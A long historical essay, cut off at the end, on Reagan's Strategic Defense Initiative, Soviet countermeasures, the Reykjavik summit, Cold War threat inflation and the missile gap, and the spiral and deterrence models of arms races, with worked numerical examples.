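Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as did many of the people who marched against his missiles. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces this wish to 1945, when Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally but his studio stopped him. In 1967, as governor of California, Reagan visited the Livermore weapons laboratory and immediately liked the idea of shooting down missiles. He did not endorse the interceptors he heard about there, because they carried nuclear warheads. He also came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, though he thought people could still prevent it.

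Reagan kept these views as president. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes a letter Reagan drafted to Brezhnev in 1981 about a world without nuclear weapons. His first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it naive and talked him out of sending it. Reagan called mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe because it can destroy the other in retaliation, "the craziest thing I ever heard of". In late 1983, Haig's successor, George Shultz, wrote a paper defending the doctrine but admitted that it made little impression. According to minutes from December 1984 quoted in War on the Rocks, Reagan's goal was "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

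Some evidence counts against Reagan's commitment to abolishing nuclear weapons. HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* quotes him asking the National Security Council in October 1981 whether the United States really wanted to give up battlefield nuclear weapons, since it needed them against larger Soviet armies. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* counts 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger in the administration by that November, including Reagan, and argues that anticommunism offset the president's qualms about the bomb. Reagan feared the Soviet Union as well as nuclear war. But he argued for abolition in private, to advisers who disliked the idea, so it was more than a slogan to calm the peace movement.

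### The speech of 23 March 1983

Late in 1982 Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, and Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, began discussing missile defence. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes the paper they produced, which insiders called "freedom from fear". The Joint Chiefs of Staff took the idea to Reagan on 11 February 1983. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) that they spent most of a long lunch on the MX missile, but that "a super idea" came out of it. He wanted to tell the world that Americans meant to "protect our people not avenge them".

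Six weeks later he announced the programme on television. About 80 per cent of the speech argued for rearming against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). In the full text, in the Los Angeles Times' *Address on Defense and National Security*, Reagan compared 1,300 Soviet warheads on intermediate-range missiles with none on the American side. He also rejected a freeze on nuclear weapons, which many Americans wanted, because he thought it would reward the Soviet buildup.

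Reagan closed his speech with the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), in which he granted that deterrence had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. But he argued that even if the superpowers agreed on large reductions, each would still depend on threatening to kill the other's people. "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" he asked. If that threat was intolerable and arms control could not remove it, the remaining course was to stop the missiles in flight. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and warned that this might take decades.

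The argument works only if the shield is almost perfect, since a few dozen warheads could destroy the largest American cities. It also barely covers the years before the shield is ready. Reagan promised to keep and modernise the nuclear deterrent in the meantime, and he had already listed a new bomber and one new Trident submarine a year. Yet he acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons, as they were in his own programme, "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

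### What his advisers wanted

Shultz learned of the plan two days before the speech. Fischer lists him and McFarlane among those who argued hard against it, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* reports that McFarlane drafted the announcement. Both accounts can be true if McFarlane wanted a research programme to bargain with and thought a shield over the whole country unrealistic. According to the Hoover Institution, McFarlane used the name "the Sting" for his scheme to trade a project of doubtful value for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. Nitze, by then an arms control adviser, hoped for a similar deal, but Reagan refused to treat the shield as a bargaining chip.

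Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, was the only senior adviser enthusiastic about the programme. He shared Reagan's dislike of mutual vulnerability and, Fischer notes, also welcomed the $26 billion coming to his department. Other Pentagon officials wanted defences that would strengthen deterrence without replacing it. A Pentagon panel under the strategist Fred Hoffman argued in October 1983 that even a partial defence of military targets would make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. Protecting missile silos is much easier than protecting cities, because a country can still retaliate if half the missiles in a field survive, whereas a defence that saves half the cities has failed. Defending silos offered another answer to the window of vulnerability, but it preserved the threat of retaliation that Reagan wanted to escape.

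Some supporters also hoped to exploit Soviet economic weakness. Lettow found that Reagan had argued since 1963 that Moscow could not keep up in an arms race with the United States and would eventually agree to deep cuts. In 1993 the Defense Department confirmed that it had run a programme in the 1980s to deceive Moscow about its missile defence research. Reagan's horror of nuclear war explains much of his commitment, but officials who mainly feared the Soviet Union had their own reasons to support the research.

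### Why a shield can look like preparation for attack

A defence that would be useless against a full attack may still cope with the few missiles left after a first strike. Suppose state B has 5,000 working warheads, and state A has 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it targets. If A attacks first, it can destroy 90 per cent of B's warheads on the ground.

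| What happens | B's warheads in flight | Interceptors per incoming object | Warheads that reach A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 5,000 | 1 for every 5 | 4,200 |
| A attacks first and B retaliates | 500 | 2 | 20 |
| The same, but B adds 500 convincing decoys | 500 | 1 | 100 |

In the first case, the shield hardly matters. In the second, A can fire two interceptors at each warhead, so only 20 get through instead of 500.

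A sensible government in A would still not attack, because 20 warheads could kill millions of people. But B's generals have to plan for a crisis in which A already expects war and is choosing between suffering 20 explosions and 4,200. Their own missiles would also do far more damage if they fired them first. In Schelling's terms, the shield raises the value of a surprise attack, so it takes less suspicion to start a war. Giving B the same shield would not solve the problem, because B could then weaken A's retaliation too, and each side would gain by striking first.

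American intelligence agencies applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union in their estimate for 1983. They judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defences against a large, undamaged American force, but would value them against "a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". Podvig cites this passage in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to explain why Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate.

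Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, despite repeated requests from his advisers to stop. Weinberger told him in February 1987 that the idea "scared the pants off" some officials, himself included. Frank Carlucci, who later succeeded Weinberger, recalled persuading Reagan to drop the offer only by pointing out that the Soviet leader did not believe him.

At a White House meeting, Shultz praised the goal of zero nuclear weapons but thought offensive forces could overwhelm any defence unless the two sides limited those forces, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. A useful shield therefore required Soviet reductions, but Moscow refused to reduce its missiles unless Washington limited the shield.

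### Research, cost and technical reviews

The Pentagon set up an office for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1984 to study weapons that could attack missiles at each stage of their flight. While its engines burn, in the first few minutes, a missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads, but a weapon can reach it in time only from space or from very close by. Researchers worked on lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors for this stage. The warheads then coast through space for about twenty minutes, and sensors must distinguish them from light decoys travelling at the same speed. Air slows the decoys when they re-enter the atmosphere, but ground-based interceptors then have only a minute or so to hit the real warheads.

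Scientists doubted from the start that these weapons could protect a whole population. Before the speech, a panel of the White House Science Council had given what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls lukewarm recommendations. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, writing for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take ten or more years of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that the system might fail catastrophically when first used, because its enormous computer programs could never be tested realistically. These reviews were much less damaging to the case for a limited defence of silos than to the case for the shield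 Reagan had described, and they did not show that every defence was impossible.

The administration requested $5.2 billion for SDI for fiscal year 1988, according to the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*. The Center for History and New Media says spending exceeded $60 billion by the end of the century without producing a working system. That figure must include later missile defence programmes, because the Clinton administration ended SDI under that name in 1993.

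### What Moscow did

Podvig, who relied largely on Kataev's papers, found little Soviet response at first. The commission that supervised the Soviet arms industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with Reagan's proposal. In August the Soviet government proposed a treaty against space weapons and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but it had been working towards such a ban before Reagan's speech. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then studied lasers and similar weapons and thought that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

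The Soviet arms industry was more enthusiastic than the political leaders. In July 1985 it won approval for two large programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. They were meant to give the Soviet Union the technology for a layered shield by 1995, but the decision did not commit anyone to deploy it. Most of the projects already existed. Industry officials even included the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle, probably to secure funding for them.

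One example of this effort was Skif, a laser weapon for use against satellites. Engineers had begun work on it in 1976 and still had no suitable laser when the 1985 decision required them to launch a mock-up quickly. By early 1987 Soviet leaders worried that the flight would undermine their own case against space weapons, so officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft launched on 15 May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

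Meanwhile Soviet engineers had found cheaper ways to defeat an American shield. They studied shorter-burning engines, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and missiles that split into several stages early in flight. They also planned to attack the American satellites. The leadership approved two programmes of such countermeasures in the summer of 1987. These were mostly contingency plans for the mid-1990s, and the Soviet Union never put the missile modifications into service. It did deploy an improved anti-satellite weapon in 1991, which Russia retired two years later. In 1990 engineers also tested a gliding warhead designed to evade defences, which Russia revived in 2004 to counter newer American defences.

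Military spending as a whole was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI probably added no measurable strain. Few of the projects were new, most never went beyond paper research, and those that did were among the cheapest. His evidence undermines the popular claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. Even Lettow, who gives Reagan's strategy considerable credit, notes that Reagan never predicted that an arms race would do so.

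### Reykjavik, October 1986

Gorbachev also hated nuclear weapons and wanted to end the arms race. In September 1986 he asked Reagan for a quick meeting, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, the following month. The State Department's *Cold War* (1986), a memorandum of their last session on 12 October, records how close they came to an agreement and why they failed.

Both sides proposed to halve their strategic weapons in five years. Over the next five, the American draft would eliminate only ballistic missiles, while the Soviet draft would eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers. Neither side would withdraw during those ten years from the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted missile defences. Reagan explained that he had heard during a break that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. He then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons.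 "We can do that," Gorbachev replied, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

They then returned to the dispute over testing. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. Reagan wanted to allow whatever research and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, and his administration read the treaty as allowing tests outside the laboratory. He had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and conservative supporters were already attacking him. He asked Gorbachev to concede the point as a favour. Gorbachev answered that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a matter of principle. He said people in Moscow would call him a dummy if he let the United States develop a space defence while both countries gave up their missiles.

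Reagan asked why anyone should object to a defence once there were no missiles for it to stop. He wanted it as insurance in case a madman built nuclear weapons again. His argument applied to the end of the ten years, but Gorbachev was thinking about the period of reductions before then. In the example above, A's shield barely affects an attack by 5,000 warheads. If a treaty had already reduced B's force to 500, the same shield would stop all but 20, even if A had not struck first. An imperfect shield could become more useful as arsenals shrank, so Gorbachev had a real reason to limit defences during the reductions.

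The dispute was out of proportion to the state of the technology. Velikhov's commission had expected no prototypes before about 2000, four years after the last missile was due to be eliminated. Shultz later said that agreeing to the laboratory limit would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest", because the research would have stayed in the laboratory for years anyway.

The two governments probably would not have carried out the larger bargain. The National Security Archive judged that abolition would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed, the History News Network reports. Many American officials did not want it. At a later White House meeting, Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, said that the United States needed nuclear weapons to deter war in Central Europe and would go on needing them for the rest of the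 lives of those present, according to another set of the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Soon after Reykjavik, Reagan ordered the Joint Chiefs to plan for eliminating ballistic missiles by 1996, without added risk and within the existing budget. That was the original American offer, which did not cover bombers or other nuclear weapons.

### Did the programme force Soviet concessions?

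Lettow infers that fear of an expensive technological contest over SDI brought Moscow to serious negotiations. Soviet leaders attacked the programme constantly, and at the Geneva summit of November 1985 Gorbachev made limits on it his sole condition for reducing weapons. The size of his offer at Reykjavik, which he tied directly to confining SDI research to the laboratory, seems to support Lettow. Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, also thinks SDI had some part in ending the Cold War, although as the programme's first chief scientist he is hardly neutral.

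The dates fit this account poorly. The two governments agreed to resume arms talks in November 1984, and Podvig found that Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. Soviet negotiators returned with much the same positions they had held in 1983. Podvig argues that Moscow wanted reductions for their own sake and saw missile defence as an obstacle to them.

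Gorbachev's conduct after Reykjavik is the best test of whether he offered to give up missiles mainly to stop SDI. He held out for limits on SDI until February 1987, then dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles and signed the INF Treaty with the American programme still under way. If stopping SDI had been his main aim, he should have withdrawn the offer once Reagan refused. The superpowers signed a treaty reducing long-range weapons in 1991, again without an agreement to confine SDI to the laboratory.

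Fischer blames both leaders for the delay. Reagan would not accept a limit that would have required him to give up little, and Gorbachev made every reduction depend on that limit. SDI also helped Soviet hard-liners, who cited it as proof that the Americans were starting a new arms race and resisted Gorbachev's proposals for that reason. The delay after Reykjavik was short for intermediate-range missiles, since the two sides had settled most of the terms there, but much longer for the long-range weapons that Reagan most wanted to abolish.

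## Electoral, industrial and bureaucratic reasons to exaggerate the threat

Caspar Weinberger welcomed missile defence both as protection against Soviet missiles and as a source of money for his department. Many people who raised alarms in the Cold War had similarly mixed motives, so it is hard to tell how much of a buildup came from fear and how much from self-interest.

People who say that a threat was inflated may mean any of three things, and historians have claimed all three about the missile gap. The first is that someone lied, which requires evidence that the speaker privately believed something else at the time. The second is that people sincerely believed what suited them. In that case their private and public statements would agree, but people with the same evidence and different interests would reach different conclusions, each convenient for those who held it. The third is that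 institutions passed on the alarming estimate and filtered out the rest, which can happen even if everyone involved is honest. In that case the estimate would lose its caveats on the way from the analysts to the public.

### What Kennedy knew in 1960

John Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and again when he ran for president. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him blaming "penny-pinching budget cutbacks", among other failings. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead "in those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s", the Arms Control Association reports.

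Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force, sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. When Allen Dulles refused to discuss the new missile estimate with senators early that year, Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day's New York Times reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead, according to a talk by the historian John Prados at the JFK Library. The ratio compared the roughly 36 ICBMs that the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have later in the year with the 12 that the United States already had. That year 47 per cent of Americans believed the Russians were ahead in producing missiles and rockets, according to the History News Network.

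Kennedy is unlikely to have known during the 1960 campaign that there was no missile gap. The historian Martin Walker says he knew, and Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that CIA briefers told him. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960 and for about half an hour on 19 September. According to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history, Dulles kept very close to the official estimates of Soviet missiles. The agencies still expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, when the United States would have about 40 ICBMs, so if Kennedy believed Dulles, he would have expected a Soviet lead.

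When Kennedy also asked where the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles answered that only the Defense Department could say. The White House at first refused to let the secretary of defense brief Kennedy, then agreed by the end of August. Day concludes in *Of myths and missiles* that after July Kennedy knew of the intelligence, but could legitimately side with the Air Force while large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed.

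Reeves has a stronger case when he calls Kennedy's answer to reporters on 8 February 1961 a lie. Kennedy said it was "premature to reach a judgment" about the missile gap, although Eisenhower had already told him that there was none and McNamara had said much the same to the press. The answer certainly spared Kennedy an embarrassing admission. But six days later, Sherman Kent acknowledged how little his staff knew about Soviet missile numbers.

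In a later conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara blamed the "myth" of the missile gap on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy jokingly described himself as another patriotic and misguided man who had spread it. The joke suggests, but does not prove, that he had believed in the gap. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, accuses the administration of keeping the myth alive to justify its buildup. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15 per cent. The best test of Preble's claim is what officials said to each other about Minuteman once they knew there was no gap.

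### What each service stood to gain

The Air Force usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy the lowest. The journalist Fred Kaplan explained at the JFK Library that a larger Soviet force gave the Air Force a case for more missiles and bombers, because it would need more to survive an attack and more to destroy the additional Soviet targets. The Army had no intercontinental missiles to buy. The Navy was about to get Polaris, but many of its officers still resented having lost an earlier budget fight to the Air Force's bombers. Kaplan added that other officials did not take the Army's and Navy's low figures very seriously because those services had an interest too. That suspicion was reasonable, but the low figures were closest to the truth.

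The services' own requests show the pattern most clearly. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, listed in September 1961 what each service chief had first proposed to buy in the next budget:

| Missiles | Army | Navy | Air Force | McNamara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman, in silos | 100 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Polaris, in submarines | 96 | 160 | 0 | 96 |

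The Air Force wanted six times as many silo-based Minutemen as the other services did, and no Polaris missiles. Its chief of staff, General LeMay, protested in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that McNamara's cuts below the services' figures were unjustified. These figures are good evidence that people believed what suited them, but not that they lied, since an officer may honestly trust the weapon he has worked with all his life. The Arms Control Association also thinks it difficult to reach firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives, though the service clearly benefited from high estimates.

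There is better evidence that alarming estimates spread more widely than cautious ones. Tim Naftali, a historian of the period, said at the JFK Library that the Air Force leaked its estimates and that journalists such as Joseph Alsop relied on the estimates with the wildest assumptions. Eisenhower could not rebut them with the U-2 photographs without revealing the aircraft. Newspaper readers therefore saw the highest numbers without the evidence against them. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who often went with Dulles to brief Congress, recalled that the agencies' findings were "sufficiently scary" to help those who wanted a new administration.

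Threat assessments continued to put the worst case first after the Cold War. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years, but none did. The Arms Control Association notes that the official 1999 estimate included likely developments but still gave possible ones the most prominence.

### How McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen

In the September 1961 memorandum, McNamara told Kennedy that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers. He still recommended 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967, with 900 in silos and 100 on mobile launchers. The Air Force wanted 2,600.

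McNamara gave military reasons for this. He wanted a force that could absorb a Soviet attack, strike the remaining Soviet bases and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He opposed building enough missiles for a disarming first strike, because it would almost certainly fail and might provoke an arms race. His calculations were a strong argument against the services' larger force, since under mid-range assumptions either force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities in 1967, and the larger one would cost about $10 billion more over five years.

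US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote that if Moscow built more missiles than expected, the United States would find out in time to expand its own programme. He was already increasing production capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month for that purpose. He could therefore have ordered fewer than 1,000 missiles and added more later if the Soviet buildup required it.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wanted to limit the number of American missiles. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, he recalled first defending what he described as Eisenhower's limit of 200, then agreeing on 400 with Carl Kaysen, the deputy national security adviser. He expected the Russians to match any American number, so "we should decide what we wanted the Russians to build", he said in another part of the interview,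 also held by the archive. When they argued before the president, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that after all the talk of a missile gap he could not ask Congress for fewer than 1,000 without getting "murdered", and Kennedy accepted this.

Wiesner was on the losing side and was speaking 25 years later, but Kaysen had written something similar in October 1963. In a note that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, Kaysen compared three years of McNamara's plans:

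| Plan | Main purpose of the missiles | American missiles planned | Soviet targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | attack Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,775 |
| 1962, for 1968 | limit damage to the United States | 2,163 | 1,510 |
| 1963, for 1969 | be certain of destroying Soviet society | 1,972 | 1,540 |

The purpose of the missiles changed every year and the list of targets shrank, but the number of missiles, including those on submarines, stayed much the same. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest force the services would accept. Kaysen expected a Pentagon analyst to answer him by finding a way to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

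By 1963 the plan was for 1,200 Minuteman missiles, and Kaysen thought 950 would do almost as well. Under expected conditions, the smaller force would kill 68 per cent of the Soviet population in retaliation and the larger one 71 per cent. The Pentagon's case for the larger force therefore depended on pessimistic assumptions about six things, including Soviet defences and the reliability of American missiles. Kaysen supposed that each pessimistic assumption was as likely to be true as the expected one, which made the chance that all six were true 1 in 64.

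This calculation treats the six worst cases as independent. A Soviet government that chose to spend much more on nuclear forces might make several of them true at once, so the real risk could have been higher. But Kaysen had been generous in giving each worst case an even chance. He still did not press for a cut, partly because it would save little in the next budget and partly because he did not want to present "a target to Goldwaterism". Senator Barry Goldwater, who ran for president the following year, accused the administration of weakness.

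The budget director, Gordon (1963), similarly pointed out in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that under expected conditions the United States could meet its goal for destroying Soviet society without any Minutemen. Among the arguments against slowing the programme, he listed the difficulty of persuading Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further strategic buildup.

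McNamara later reduced the goal to 1,000 missiles, all of which were on alert by the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. These papers support part of Preble's claim. Officials who knew that the gap had never existed kept ordering missiles partly because they feared Congress and the armed services. That fear helps to explain why McNamara chose more than 400. But he also refused most of what the Air Force wanted, and his military analysis helps to explain why he did not choose 2,600.

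### Contractors and constituencies

In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of a military-industrial complex, the combination of large armed forces and a large arms industry. Naftali connects the warning to Eisenhower's frustration over the missile gap. The warning is credible because Eisenhower had been a general and had dealt with these pressures for eight years as president, but he did not measure how far contractors had changed any decision.

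A proper test of whether missile contracts and bases influenced Congress would compare the votes of members whose districts had them with the votes of members whose districts did not. It would also have to control for party and prior views of the Soviet Union, because a member who feared Moscow might seek both the contracts and a larger budget. The locations of the bases cannot settle the question. The Air Force eventually put Minutemen in Missouri, Symington's state, but he had been warning of a gap before any Minuteman base existed. People in Nevada and Utah later fought to keep the MX out, so large military projects did not always please nearby voters.

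The more specific evidence about industry concerns what people at contractors believed and their access to officials. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before joining the CIA, recalled that he and his colleagues sincerely believed the Soviet Union was ahead. They were working on Air Force contracts and, he said, were under the Air Force's influence. Their employer profited from the race, but Poteat's account suggests that they got their fear from the Air Force rather than inventing it to win business.

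The government also asked industry to help judge the threat. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers about missiles, drawn from companies, universities and other parts of the government. The Arms Control Association warns that officials often hire firms to assess foreign weapons that the same firms could win contracts to counter. This conflict of interest does not always produce alarm. Laurence Hyland worked for a defence contractor, yet in 1959 his panel found the Soviet missile programme slower than expected.

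General Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it important to keep a production base for Minuteman missiles so that the force could grow quickly (*Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, 1961). Keeping a factory open for this military reason would benefit its owners and workers even if none of them had lobbied for it.

### Rival design bureaus in the Soviet Union

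Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections and had no private contractors, but they did have rival missile design bureaus. In the late 1960s, these bureaus and their political and military allies split over the future of the missile force, in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". Mikhail Yangel's bureau in Ukraine and Vladimir Chelomei's near Moscow each offered a replacement for the UR-100, the small missile that made up most of the force. The government built both, along with a large missile from Yangel's bureau.

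| Missile | Bureau | Warheads | Number in 1985, including improved versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR UR-100 (SS-17) | Yangel | 4 | 140 |
| UR-100N (SS-19) | Chelomei | 6 | 360 |
| R-36M (SS-18) | Yangel | 8 | 308 |

The first two missiles did nearly the same job. Development of both began in 1970, both entered service in 1975, and their warheads had the same power and almost the same accuracy. Podvig concludes that the government chose these three missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting old silos.

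The bureaus' rivalry better explains why there were three types of missile than why Moscow wanted multiple warheads at all. Podvig attributes the multiple warheads mainly to the needs of retaliation. The bureaus did not need to exaggerate the American threat to get their missiles built, since political leaders who would not choose between two designs could approve both. But in 1977 American intelligence agencies cited the undiminished "trend and vigor" of the Soviet programme, which Podvig attributes mainly to industrial inertia, as evidence of hostile intentions.

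### Where interest does not explain the alarm

Eisenhower also had reasons to exaggerate the threat. Buying many more missiles would have pleased the Air Force and deprived the Democrats of an issue that was hurting Nixon, his vice president and his party's candidate. He enlarged the missile programme after Sputnik, but refused much of what the alarmists wanted. His incentives differed somewhat from Kennedy's, because he could not run again, wanted to limit spending and would have been blamed for any gap. He had also seen the U-2 photographs. His example shows that a president can resist these pressures, though his military reputation and being in his final term made it easier.

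CIA analysts made large errors even though their agency bought no missiles. Prados points out that the CIA did have its own interest, because it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their preserve. But an agency can build a reputation with low figures as well as high ones. Kaplan gives a more convincing explanation, which is that nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States. A few dozen missiles could not do that, so an analyst who accepted such a low number also had to question his beliefs about Soviet aims. Stoertz found in a 1968 review that the analysts had also meant to revise their figures gradually, which kept the estimates high after the first doubts appeared. Fear of the Soviet Union and ordinary caution could produce these mistakes even in analysts who did not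 hope to gain from them.

From 1963 the estimates were too low instead of too high, and even the Air Force forecast too few Soviet missiles. A service that always inflated the threat to enlarge its budget would not have done this. But low forecasts helped McNamara, who was trying to limit the Minuteman force, because the limit was easier to defend if the Soviet programme was expected to be small.

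Kaysen and Gordon also relied on the low forecasts, and Gordon assured Johnson that there was "a solid basis" for them. Kaysen's note projected that the Soviet Union would have 1,342 missile launchers of all ranges in 1969, including those on submarines, but by 1970 it had almost that many ICBMs alone. His claim that 950 Minutemen would be enough to cover every Soviet launcher and bomber base was therefore wrong. The error weakened his main argument much less, because American submarines and bombers could still destroy Soviet cities however many missiles the Soviet Union had in silos.

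## The spiral model and the deterrence model applied to the cases

Jerome Wiesner wanted fewer Minuteman missiles because he expected the Soviet Union to match whatever the United States built. General Walsh of Air Force intelligence thought Soviet leaders would settle for nothing less than superiority, which implied that American restraint would not stop their buildup. Political scientists have developed both views into general models of how rivals respond to each other's weapons.

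### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem, which he called the security dilemma. States have no government above them to protect them from attack, so each gathers power to make itself safer. This makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. British leaders correctly saw the new German fleet as a weapon against Britain but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. Good intentions do not remove the problem, because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors.

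### What each model predicts

Jervis set out the two models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he wrote only of "deterrence", and the label "deterrence model" came later. In both models, a government misjudges its rival and chooses a policy in the mistaken belief that it will make the rival comply. The policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model.

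| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | Security | Gains at others' expense |
| If one side arms | The rival takes fright and arms too | The rival becomes more cautious |
| If one side makes a concession | The rival relaxes and may reciprocate | The rival sees weakness and demands more |
| The typical mistake | Treating a frightened state as an aggressor | Treating an aggressor as a frightened state |

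British policy towards Hitler is the standard example of the mistake in the last column. Many British leaders thought that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy.

A government can easily interpret the same events to fit either model. If a rival arms after we do, it may be frightened, or it may have been ambitious all along. If it stays quiet, our strength may have deterred it, or it may never have planned anything. Delays make it even harder to tell which model fits, because a missile that appears during a period of restraint may be a response to a buildup ten years earlier.

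A government that is sure of its own good intentions also tends to see objections as proof of guilt. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." The Soviet Union would have objected to the treaty whether it was frightened or aggressive, so its objection could not show which it was.

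*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) judges leaders' motives by what they wrote and said in private. Jervis reasons that if behaviour alone revealed motives, governments would recognise when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it.

### A worked example

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) give payoffs for a game devised by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Two governments choose at the same time whether to arm or show restraint, and neither knows whether the other is peaceful or ambitious. A peaceful government likes mutual restraint best, while an ambitious one prefers to be the only side that arms. Each payoff is what an outcome is worth to the government making the choice.

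| Choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful government shows restraint | 2 | −1 |
| Peaceful government arms | 1 | 0 |
| Ambitious government shows restraint | 1 | −1 |
| Ambitious government arms | 2 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is peaceful, and assume for now that a peaceful rival shows restraint and an ambitious one arms. A peaceful government expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, from restraint and *p* from arming. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is more than one half. If two peaceful governments each think the other is only 40 per cent likely to be peaceful, both will arm and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shown restraint.

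In a single encounter, an ambitious government can expect 2*p* − 1 from restraint and 2*p* from arming. Arming is always better by 1, so the government will arm however much it trusts its rival. If the game continues indefinitely, even an ambitious government may prefer restraint, because arming now could lead the other side to stop cooperating.

The threshold of one half depends on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If that outcome is worth −*c* instead of −1, restraint is the better choice for a peaceful government when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The government must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful if *c* is 9, but only more than 20 per cent sure if *c* is one quarter.

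Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A country with missile submarines that an enemy cannot find loses little if the other side secretly builds more missiles, so it can take chances that a country with bombers exposed on a few airfields cannot. For the same reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

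### Costly signals

A peaceful government could escape the problem if it could prove its intentions. Promises don't prove them because an aggressor can make the same promises, so the government needs a signal that would require an aggressor to give up more than a peaceful state would. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, and Kydd have argued that military policy can send such signals. If a government gives up weapons suited to attack, or invests mainly in defence, it loses little unless it was planning to attack.

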